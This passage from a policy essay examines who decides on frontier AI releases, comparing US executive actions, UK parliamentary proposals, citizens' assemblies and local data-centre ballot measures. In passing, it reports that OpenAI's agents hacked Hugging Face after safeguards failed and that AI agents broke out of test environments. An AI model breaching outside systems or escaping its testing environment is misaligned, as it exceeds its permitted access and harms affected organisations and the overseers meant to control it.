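The government did not announce a public comment period at any of these steps. Companies took part in most of them.

| Step | Who influenced it | What officials or companies published |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | The US institute and developers | A summary |
| Executive order, 2 June | The White House, with pressure from industry | The full order |
| Export controls, 12 to 30 June | The Commerce Department | Announcements, but not the original letter at the time |
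| GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July | The government and OpenAI | OpenAI's explanation, but not the names of its partners |
| Voluntary framework, August | The government, with comments from companies | None of the text |
| Accord, September to December | The White House and six companies | The main commitments and dates |

Members of Congress could question officials afterwards, as they did with Kessler, but they had no vote on any of these steps. Trump was elected, so his administration's interventions have some democratic authority that a company's decision lacks. But voters can hold him or his party to account only if they can find out what officials did and why.

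### Anthropic's pause

Companies still make most release decisions. The government held back models from two developers for less than three weeks each. Its framework is voluntary and does not cover open models. Many companies with less advanced systems appear unlikely to take part.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He had also delayed the main training of the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

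This pause is more cautious than anything the American government has publicly asked of a developer since the summer, and many people who told pollsters they wanted AI to slow down would probably welcome it. But Anthropic chose which risk mattered, judged its own filters inadequate, and will decide when they are good enough. People who think the pause is too short, or who urgently need the next model for medical research, have no more say in these decisions than they had in the Commerce Department's letter.

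One company's caution also has limited effect if its competitors carry on. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### Speed and secrecy

There are good reasons to make some release decisions in private. If someone finds a way round a model's safeguards, criminals may find it too. A 30-day comment period would give them time to use it, and publishing the technique would help them do so. Officials may also have learned of the danger from a spy or an intercepted message, and need to protect that source. It would be unreasonable to expect Lutnick to have consulted the public on whether Fable 5's safeguards were failing that afternoon.

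But none of this explains why the government had no public rules for such an emergency. Anthropic had announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, about two months before the withdrawal. After the June order, officials took another 60 days to write the framework. A comment period as long as NTIA's would have taken half of that time. That would have left little time for the rest of the work, but three companies managed to comment on a draft before the deadline.

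The argument about classified evidence also covers only part of what the government has withheld. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export rules have long contained public thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while the government keeps its methods of assessment secret. Companies can work out whether a rule applies to them without seeing any intelligence. De Mooy wants the government to publish similar criteria for AI, covering which models it reviews, how long a review lasts, who gets early access and how a developer can appeal. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works.

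Companies can design models to stay just below public thresholds. One common threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> calculations during training, but a company could stop at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and then improve the model with further training that uses little computing power. De Mooy therefore treats such a number only as a first filter, to use alongside tests of what a model can do. Keeping the framework secret does little to prevent such gaming, because the companies that have seen the framework are the ones with the most to gain from it.

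Secrecy can make the framework less effective. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a concern that companies officials have not briefed may decline to submit their models because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. Public comment is most useful while officials can still change a draft, so it is odd that another defence of the secrecy was that the framework was still changing.

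Publishing a weakness is usually safe once the company has fixed it. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page report on how its models had hacked Hugging Face in July and why its safeguards had failed. The same day METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI explained a serious security failure within about six weeks, so the government could probably have explained by the autumn why it withdrew two models in June.

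A few facts might have to stay secret for longer, such as an intelligence source or the names of power companies testing a model on their defences. Officials could still publish how many models they had reviewed, how long each review took and how many they had restricted.

Public debate beforehand would matter most for the choices that expertise cannot settle. One such choice is what should happen if the 30 days run out and testers still do not know whether a model is safe. De Mooy thinks the company should then be free to release it unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This protects companies from endless delay. But the Americans who backed a pause in the Future of Life Institute's poll might prefer to keep the model off the market until the doubt is resolved. People can debate which rule is better without seeing any particular model's test results.

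## Parliament as the decision-maker: British proposals and an earlier example

A parliament could decide whether companies may sell a model while its testers still have doubts about it. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs proposed that elected politicians decide how much risk from AI the country accepts. Parliament made a comparable decision in 2015 when, after several years of public consultation, it voted to allow a fertility treatment that the law had prohibited.

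### Guardrails for growth

The proposal is in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour, two are Conservative and two are Liberal Democrat. *Guardrails for growth* praises the UK institute's research but points out that the institute depends on companies' cooperation. Nothing guarantees that the institute will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

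The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, three of which directly concern who decides. Britain has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much, the state has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and the institute has no legal right to test models. MPs had raised this last problem before. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that some developers had not given the institute access, and wanted the next government to name them.

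Filling one of these gaps would achieve little without filling the other two. Suppose Parliament ruled that no company could sell a model that broke into a secure test network in more than one out of ten runs. If the government had no right of access to the model, a company could avoid the rule by refusing the test. If the government could not halt deployment, a company could fail the test and sell the model anyway. If ministers had both powers but there were no published limit, developers could not predict which models ministers would stop. That was the main complaint about the American government's action against Anthropic in June.

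The other seven gaps include compulsory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, protection for whistleblowers, and stronger safeguards for the release of open weights. The committee also suggested that Britain might need to legally require developers to prevent harm.

The committee concluded that the decision about what level of risk is acceptable "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It wanted research, innovation and academic institutions to inform that decision. This would take the final judgment away from companies and testers. But the report's summary includes no role for the public in setting the limits. It describes the public mainly as people who have to trust AI before they will use it, and who will need to "rethink traditional assumptions" about safety.

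The committee's wording also gives Parliament less power than it may seem to, because a government can be accountable to Parliament even if ministers set every limit themselves and answer MPs' questions afterwards. Parliament would have much more control if the limits took effect only after MPs approved them.

The committee mostly heard from insiders. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded to them, and the UK institute appeared last, alongside government officials. The committee agreed its report four weeks later, also drawing on earlier hearings and written evidence.

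It is now inviting evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. Anyone can normally respond to a committee's call for evidence, so a member of the public could use this one to argue for a particular limit on risk. The committee would not have to adopt the suggestion, and the government could reject it even if the committee did.

### The human rights committee's priorities

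Two months earlier, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called for AI legislation, but because of largely different harms. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on discrimination, privacy, and people's inability to get redress when AI harms them.

| | Business committee | Human rights committee |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 18 November 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
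| Members | 11 MPs | 6 MPs and 6 peers |
| Main concerns | Cyberattacks, other misuse, loss of control and open models | Discrimination, privacy and lack of redress |
| An example it gives | AI agents that broke out of test environments | AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities |
| Main proposals | Legal powers over frontier models, and a duty on developers to prevent harm | An AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses |

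When these legislators considered AI's harms for themselves, they emphasized bias and privacy, which the UK institute had dropped from its list. But they were looking at every kind of AI, including simple systems the institute would have no reason to test.

The two committees agree that developers should bear more responsibility. The human rights committee found that large AI companies can pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot risks. Its 20 recommendations include a duty on developers to check for harm and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, argued for a single AI regulator with real enforcement powers.

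This committee took longer over its work. It opened its inquiry in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Its witnesses included academics, campaigners, regulators and technology companies. The committee does not list prisoners as a type of witness, although campaigners can speak for a prisoner whom a computer has wrongly classed as dangerous.

Legislators are divided over whether to prioritise preventing a future catastrophe or dealing with present harms, as Breese (2026) describes in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Parliament could do both, but its time is limited, and a new regulator would have to decide where to send its staff first. The two committees can only recommend priorities. MPs would have to choose priorities if they voted on a bill, but the government has not given them a bill to vote on.

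### The government's response

Ministers have been reluctant to introduce a general AI law. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked about Matt Clifford, the former vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

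Later that month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). At the Labour Party conference he was less open to legislation. According to Breese, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal.

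John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese's publication partner Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban on training. Even if the argument were right, it would not help much, because a law against building a model in Britain does not protect anyone there from one built in California.

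On 12 October, the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The government chose to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and covers essential services such as energy and water. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that ministers would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, but he did not mention consulting the public.

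The government tabled an amendment a week later. More detailed rules and a consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. For example, if an energy company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the law.

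Such a clause could fill part of the gap in access to models. But Smith objects that the government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, probably leaving one day for real scrutiny. She also worries that regulation will delay Britain's access to new models, but her objection to the timing holds with or without that concern. With only a day to read a clause, MPs can approve or reject it, but they have little chance to find out what their constituents think or to propose something better.

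Some peers want to go further. In September they called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) calls these powers a "kill switch".

### The Prime Minister's statements of 30 November

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, discussed the subject on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of Commons committees. Byrne (2026) published part of the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read out passages from the UK institute's letter to him, including its warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute said it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in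 the previous six months combined.

He set out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, which he wants to call the Manchester Compact and conclude during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, who might work inside the companies, check how developers manage the risks.
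- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Byrne told him that these echoed many of the committee's principles. They cover incident reporting and independent checks, but they don't include a limit on acceptable risk or a power to stop a release. Those omissions are two of the three gaps that matter most for deciding who is in charge.

The Prime Minister's Office also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. Burnham sent the Liaison Committee a two-page letter on AI the same day (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

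Burnham described his statement as the start of "a new conversation about AI". So far he has mostly talked to people who run AI companies or governments. He told MPs that his position came from discussions with the companies, the institute and other leaders. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. The announcement did not include a public consultation on which risks Britain should accept, an AI Bill or the new regulator that the human rights committee wanted.

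The human rights committee's deadline for a government reply was 14 November. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its full reply to *Guardrails for growth* is not due until January 2027.

### How Parliament decided on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have a few genes of their own. Children inherit these genes from their mothers, and faults in them can cause severe or fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the main genetic material from the mother's egg or embryo into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria. The child has genes from three people, although the donor contributes only 37 of roughly 20,000.

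Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, as Parliament had amended it in 2008, already prohibited this treatment by barring clinics from placing a genetically altered egg or embryo in a woman. But the Act allowed ministers to write regulations lifting the ban for serious mitochondrial disease, if both Houses of Parliament approved them.

In January 2012 ministers asked the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to find out what the public thought. It used five methods that year.

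| Method | Who took part |
|---|---|
| Workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, each meeting twice | About 30 people in each city |
| Face-to-face survey | 979 people, chosen to represent the public |
| Two open meetings | About 90 people |
| Patient focus group | 6 people |
| Open questionnaire | 1,836 responses |

In March 2013 the authority advised ministers that there was general support for allowing the treatment if it was safe enough and properly regulated. But more respondents to the open questionnaire opposed allowing it than supported it. The authority had reason to give the questionnaire less weight, since people with strong views are more likely to fill one in, and the workshops gave participants time to learn about the treatment. Still, opponents could fairly complain that the authority's conclusion did not match the responses from the part of the exercise with the most participants.

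The Department of Health published draft regulations in 2014 and consulted again. By then it had decided in favour of the treatment and was asking how to regulate it. More than 1,800 people and organisations replied, and most of them opposed the treatment itself, but the government went ahead. If the process had ended there, it would have been the kind of consultation Arnstein criticised, because officials had asked for views and overruled them.

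Parliament still had to vote on the regulations. On 3 February 2015 MPs approved them by 382 votes to 128. It was a free vote, so the parties did not tell their members how to vote. MPs had only 90 minutes to debate the regulations and could approve or reject them but not amend them. Three weeks later the House of Lords voted 280 to 48 against delaying the regulations for further study, and then approved them.

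Clinics still needed a licence from the authority before they could offer the treatment, and the authority also has to approve each patient. A clinic in Newcastle received the first licence in March 2017, and by July 2025 the Newcastle team had reported eight births.

### What the AI cases lack

| Step | Mitochondrial donation | Frontier AI in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Position before any decision | Illegal | Legal |
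| Public consultation on whether to allow it | Yes, in 2012 | No |
| Government-backed safety review | Three reviews by an expert panel, from 2011 to 2014 | Tests by the UK institute, when companies cooperate |
| Binding vote on a specific proposal | Yes, in both Houses | No |
| Permission for each provider | Licence for the clinic, and approval for each patient | None |

The legal starting point probably made the biggest difference. The fertility treatment was illegal, and supporters had to persuade the public and Parliament to change the law, so the government kept control while it consulted in 2012. AI companies are already free to release their models, so several new ones will go on sale if a minister spends a year consulting.

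The ban also delayed treatment. More than five years passed between the request for a consultation and the first licence, and some women who might have had a healthy child became too old to be treated. A similar ban on new AI models could delay useful medicines or software that finds security flaws. Whether the ban would be worth such delays depends on how dangerous the models are, which the public and the experts disagree about.

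Parliament could not repeat this process for every model, but it could set general rules, as it did for fertility treatment. MPs approved two techniques and the conditions for using them, then left decisions about individual patients to a regulator. For AI, they could vote on a limit for each category of risk and on who may stop a model that exceeds it. The institute could then apply those limits to a new model in days or weeks. MPs would need to review the limits regularly, because AI models' abilities change much faster than fertility techniques.

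The fertility regulator was also better placed to consider views from outside its field. By law, its chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and such professionals must be a minority of its members. The UK institute's first advisers, by contrast, were mostly specialists. Specialists could still advise a board with a lay majority, as they advised the fertility regulator, but the board would decide how much risk is acceptable.

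Fertility treatment was in one respect easier to vote on than frontier AI, because MPs could weigh a known disease against the uncertain risks of two techniques. A frontier model has many uses, which makes it harder to write a single proposal for MPs to vote on. But the public has a stronger claim to be asked about frontier AI. The risks of the fertility techniques fell mainly on families who had asked for the treatment, while a cyberattack using a frontier model could harm people who have never used AI.

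### Limits of parliamentary control

Parliament could regulate every British fertility clinic, but the business committee acknowledges that most of the companies developing the best AI models are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Even if Parliament stopped a British hospital from buying a dangerous American model, a criminal abroad could still use that model to attack the hospital. In 2016 an American team announced a birth after using mitochondrial donation in Mexico, outside American restrictions, but that birth put nobody in Britain at risk.

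Open weights make the problem worse, because people in Britain can download a model that its developer never offered for sale there. Narayan conceded in his October speech that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". An international agreement could help, but ministers would negotiate it, and MPs could probably only accept or reject the finished text, not rewrite it.

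Parliament has some power over foreign companies that want British customers, but it has to use that power carefully because those companies may withhold their models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that 7% of models were released later in Britain than in the United States, or not at all. In the EU, the figure was 11%. The difference is small, considering that the EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not. Other things could explain it, but these figures give no reason to think that passing a law would cut Britain off from most new models.

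The institute's access to models also depends partly on the US government. In his October statement, Narayan told MPs that Britain had kept access to unreleased models after weeks of work with the companies and that government, including a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. He confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A legal right of access would make Britain less dependent on such diplomacy, but it could be hard to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in Britain.

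MPs also need experts to explain what they are voting on. Rough notes that researchers still disagree about what risks AI poses, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Most MPs cannot settle such disagreements themselves, and many of the people who can explain them work for an AI company or used to. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Committees can demand documents and witnesses, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but they can do little to make someone in California comply. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee investigating disinformation.

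Even a well-informed Parliament may not follow the public's wishes on AI. Labour has still not introduced the binding rules it promised in 2024. A voter who cares about this can vote for another party, but that party may have a worse AI policy, or the voter may prefer Labour on health, tax and housing. Burnham became Prime Minister in 2026 without a general election, so voters have not had a chance to judge his plans for AI. They may have to wait until 2029, by which time companies will have released many more models.

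## Citizens' assemblies and direct votes on AI

Between general elections, voters could influence AI policy in two ways. A government can ask a small group chosen by lot to study a question and advise it, or it can let everyone vote. A British non-profit tried a version of the first approach in November 2023. In 2026, dozens of American communities voted on the data centres that companies use to train and run AI models.

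### The People's Panel on AI

While ministers and AI companies met at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the non-profit Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public as the People's Panel on AI. According to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*, the Sortition Foundation, which specialises in selection by lot, chose them at random to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups and familiarity with AI, and also took account of where they lived.

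The members met over four days. They attended parts of the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the summit, and watched the summit on a livestream. They also questioned experts and tried AI tools. The organisers asked them to compare what they had learned with their hopes, to imagine how the public might take part in decisions about AI, and to make recommendations. The organisers did not ask them to choose risks for the new UK institute to test for.

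A paper from the AI Fringe lists the Panel's seven recommendations. Members wanted a global governing body for AI that included citizens, and a British system that "places citizens at the heart of decision making". Experts would supply evidence, and citizens would make decisions with the government, which counts as partnership on Arnstein's ladder. The Panel also wanted public education about AI, retraining partly funded by employers, and a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when something went wrong. The other recommendations were to put human needs first and to continue the national conversation and keep the Panel in place.

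Members also discussed "red lines", and thought AI should not widen inequality, support discriminatory profiling, abuse personal data or replace human contact where people are better for the job. After most of a week on the subject, the group's main concerns therefore included bias and privacy, which the UK institute later dropped from its list.

No one appears to have been obliged to reply to the Panel. The government was not among its listed supporters, and the published accounts include no promise by ministers or companies to respond. By contrast, OpenAI had agreed to reply to the 1,000 Americans who voted on AI risks that June.

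The Panel's work had modest follow-up after the summit. Two weeks later, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) reported that an article about an event on AI and climate change had mentioned the Panel, and asked readers to send in other mentions. Early the next year, members took part in discussions about AI in education, one of them at a school conference in Truro, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel Bulletin* (2024). The AI Fringe paper welcomed the attention to bias, privacy and skills in the government's response to its white paper consultation. But many people had raised those issues, so the response is very weak evidence that the Panel changed anything.

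### Governments that asked first

Before the summit, a British peer asked the AI minister how the government planned to involve the public. The minister pointed to two earlier consultations with just over 400 responses each, the peer reported in City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan*. The only open parts of the summit preparations were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn.

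The peer preferred Taiwan's approach. In 2015 the Taiwanese government consulted the public and groups such as taxi unions on how to regulate Uber, and included some of their recommendations in its policy. This shows that a government can act on public deliberation about a new technology, but the consultation was about ride-hailing, not AI, and it was not a citizens' assembly because taxi unions took part.

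Taiwan later worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on "alignment assemblies" about AI, which combine online discussions with a survey. Participants could vote on a statement that governments should slow down AI development. In November 2023 it was too early to tell whether their answers would change policy.

Organisers can give an assembly more freedom by how they word the question. In 2023, a citizens' jury of 30 Australians spent 18 days, mostly online, considering in which circumstances, if any, health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The words "if any" allowed the jury to reject all such uses. The jury also had a narrower subject than the People's Panel and more time to study it.

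### Plans for permanent and global assemblies

Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Its roughly 30 supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly and Ugandan Women in AI. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of a series of events in Geneva, and then published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

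Community assemblies would suit decisions about using AI locally, such as whether a police force should have facial recognition. For frontier models, a global assembly makes more sense because a model released in California can harm people anywhere. But the UN dialogue is a forum for governments to talk. It cannot order a company to run a test or stop a release, so an assembly that advised it could influence those decisions only indirectly.

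The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a Scottish proposal for a permanent, properly funded assembly. A permanent body could check what ministers had done with its last recommendations, which the People's Panel had little power to do. It could also respond to a new kind of risk without first spending months recruiting members. Members would need to rotate so that they did not gradually become insiders.

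### Small groups without power

The main objection to assemblies is that they are small and advisory. If one in ten people held a view, a random group of 11 would have a 31% chance of including nobody who held it (0.9¹¹). For a group of 100, the chance is less than 1 in 10,000. Matching members to the population by age or region helps only with views that vary with those traits.

Organisers also influence an assembly by choosing what its members hear. The Fringe's partners included Google DeepMind and Accenture as well as charities and universities. A facilitator reported that some members left with fewer fears about AI, and Arnstein put exercises that "educate" participants out of their objections near the bottom of her ladder. But these members also called for laws with real penalties and asked why Britain was not following the EU, so the week had not turned them into supporters of government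 policy.

The Panel answered doubts about ordinary people's judgment by saying that "we citizens can do jury service". Jurors do make life-changing decisions after hearing experts disagree, but they decide one case under a law that Parliament wrote, while an assembly on AI would help write the rule for everyone. The comparison is a good reason to take an assembly's advice seriously, but not to make it binding on its own.

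A government could give an assembly more influence without handing over the decision. It could promise in advance to answer every recommendation in writing, or to put the main ones to a vote in Parliament. Ireland went further on abortion. In 2017, a citizens' assembly that had studied the issue in detail recommended changing the constitution, and voters approved the change in a referendum the following year.

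### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres. The side that limited or opposed data centres won in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centres only | 12 | Approved |
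| Six-month pause | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement in favour of data centres | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning land for industrial use | 4 | Rejected |
| Allowing data centres on a particular site | 1 | Rejected |
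| Upholding terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Review requirement for some developments, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

Only the Harwood result favoured the industry, but the 40-to-1 tally overstates the legal effect because nine of the measures were non-binding. The four rezoning votes were all in Wilmington, Ohio. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that residents there had challenged the rezoning of four parcels for a single $6 billion project.

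Residents wrote most of the questions. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, reports that by September, 31 of 38 measures had qualified through citizens' petitions and local councils had referred the other seven. Because these voters could propose a ban as well as vote for it, they had much more control of the agenda, in Dahl's sense, than anyone who answered the consultations on AI testing.

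Officials sometimes tried to stop these votes. In Trenton, Ohio, the council rejected a petition with 336 valid signatures because it thought 820 were needed, or 10% of everyone eligible to vote. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the threshold was 10% of the 1,277 votes cast at the last municipal election, so 128 signatures were enough (Bot Mutiny, *Data Center Bans Go to Voters in 3 Towns Before Nov 3*, 2026). But in Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre.

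### What the measures did in law

Trenton's measure bans data centres that need more than 25 megawatts of power, and about 80% of voters supported it. The property company Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there. Prologis sued the city on 12 November, arguing that the ban could not cancel permits already granted and that the company had spent more than $42 million on the project (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). The city said it would defend the case. If Prologis wins, the ban will still apply to future large data centres, but not to the one that prompted the vote.

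Voters in Emporia, Kansas, approved a ban on facilities that need more than 10 megawatts of power or 100,000 gallons of water a day. Before the vote, the city had asked a court whether this was a proper subject for a citizens' initiative. The court let the vote go ahead but suspended any legal effect "regardless of the election outcome" until it ruled.

Alhambra, near Los Angeles, asked voters to confirm the council's existing ban on data centres and prohibit them "in all zones of the City", so that later councillors could not lift the ban without another vote. Voters in neighbouring Monterey Park had passed a similar measure earlier in the year by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). Such votes are among the strongest forms of public control in the cases so far, because politicians cannot reverse them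 on their own.

### Land, power and water

These measures control what companies build on a site and how much electricity and water they may use there, which were also the voters' main concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) cites an organiser in northern Florida who said that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. *Data Center Restrictions Make the Ballot in Dozens of US Cities* (Thornton, 2026) reports that many opponents also worried about air pollution and noise, or objected to local officials signing secrecy agreements with developers.

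None of the 41 measures governs what a model is tested for or whether a company may release it. Emporia's ordinance comes closest, because its definition of a data centre includes facilities for training AI. But it would treat a centre that trained a dangerous model the same as one that streamed films if both used the same amount of power. A company that cannot build in Emporia can also train the same model in another state and sell it to Emporia's residents.

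Enough local bans could still slow AI development by making computing power scarcer. Thornton cites an estimate that local opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, though some of those projects may only be delayed or may move elsewhere. The Week's *The data center backlash* considers a national halt unlikely because so many officials want the investment, and expects six technology companies to spend about $1 trillion on data centres in 2027. Any slowdown would affect useful and dangerous models alike.

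### Yes or no, and only here

Critics object that direct votes reduce a technical choice to yes or no. A Trenton resident who would have accepted a 50-megawatt data centre with strict noise limits could not vote for one. This is a disadvantage compared with an assembly, whose members can bargain and change the proposal.

However, a yes-or-no vote can approve a detailed rule. In Grove City, Ohio, voters decided that certain developments would need voters' approval if they used more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. They could set these thresholds without designing the projects themselves. Voters could similarly require independent testing of every frontier model and leave the design of the tests to experts.

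The other objection is that a local vote binds only one place. This matters more for a cyberattack that uses a model built elsewhere than for noise and water, which are mostly local problems. A vote in a large state would have more effect, particularly in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. MultiState, which follows state legislation, explains that an initiative lets citizens propose a new policy, while a referendum lets them overturn one that lawmakers have passed. Where state law allows initiatives, citizens could try to write their own rule about frontier models.

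A statewide measure on AI models would need far more support than a local one to get on the ballot. Campaigners for an Ohio-wide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 signatures, over 3,000 times as many as the petitioners in Trenton. They missed the July deadline and now hope for a vote in November 2027. Even if a state's voters approved a rule about models, federal law might override it, and the rule could not stop people elsewhere from releasing open weights.

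### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, a proposal from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. According to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay until most scientists agree that such AI can be developed safely and kept under control, and until developing it has "strong public buy-in".

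The second condition is separate from the first. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligent system was safe, the public might refuse it because it would leave most people without work, and under the Statement that refusal would be enough to keep the ban. Most consultations on AI testing assume that companies will build the model, whereas the Statement would ban building it until the public agrees.

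But the Statement is short and does not define "strong", specify which public it means or say who should judge. Its popularity cannot settle these questions. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from left and right. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI, also has varied backers, from a teachers' union to a group of Christian leaders. This breadth is impressive, but people choose whether to sign, so signatures show only that many people care.

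An opinion poll would be the cheapest measure. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the Statement's backers found 64% agreed with it and 5% supported the status quo. That is evidence of support for a ban now. A poll on lifting the ban would need a different question, about a particular system and the evidence that it was safe, and the answers could depend heavily on the wording.

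A referendum would be harder to dismiss, but someone would have to decide who could vote. If, hypothetically, 60% of people in a country of 300 million wanted superintelligence and 35% did in a country of 1.4 billion, the first country would have a clear majority in favour, but only about 39% of the two populations together would agree. If the system could endanger everyone, consent from the country that builds it is not enough. But a vote in every country is hardly realistic, since some governments do not hold free elections.

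Organisers of citizens' assemblies could choose members by lot in many countries, give them the same evidence and ask them the same question. Their answers would be better informed than poll responses, but a government that rejected the result could say that a few thousand people had no right to decide for billions. It would probably be best for assemblies to examine the evidence and write the question, and for countries to then hold national votes on it wherever possible.

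Whoever certified the result would need to have no stake in it. That rules out the developers and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the ban. A government might be just as unsuitable if it feared that a rival country would build superintelligence first. Election authorities could certify national votes, and a treaty could set the question, the required majority and which countries count before anyone knew the result. The treaty would also have to set how long consent lasts, because the public could change its mind after the ban ended, when it might be too late to stop development.

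There is currently no such ban. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Without a ban, companies can keep trying to build superintelligence whether or not the public agrees.

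## What the cases share, where they differ, and the case for more public control

The table compares twelve cases by who could take part, whether participants could reject the technology, what had to happen to their answers, and how much power the result had over developers.

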